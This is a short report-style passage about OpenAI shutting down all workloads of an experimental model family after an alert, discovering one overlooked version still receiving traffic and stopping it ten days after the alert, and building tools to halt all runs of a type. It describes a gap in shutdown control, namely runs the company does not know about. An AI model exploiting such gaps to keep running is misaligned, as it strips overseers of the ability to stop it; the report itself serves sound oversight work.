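To stop a model completely, a company has to know everywhere it is running. By 23 July, OpenAI had recorded every workload using the experimental model's family as shut down. It then found another version still receiving a little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI is building tools that let responders halt all runs of a given type at once, but these will only work on runs the company knows about.
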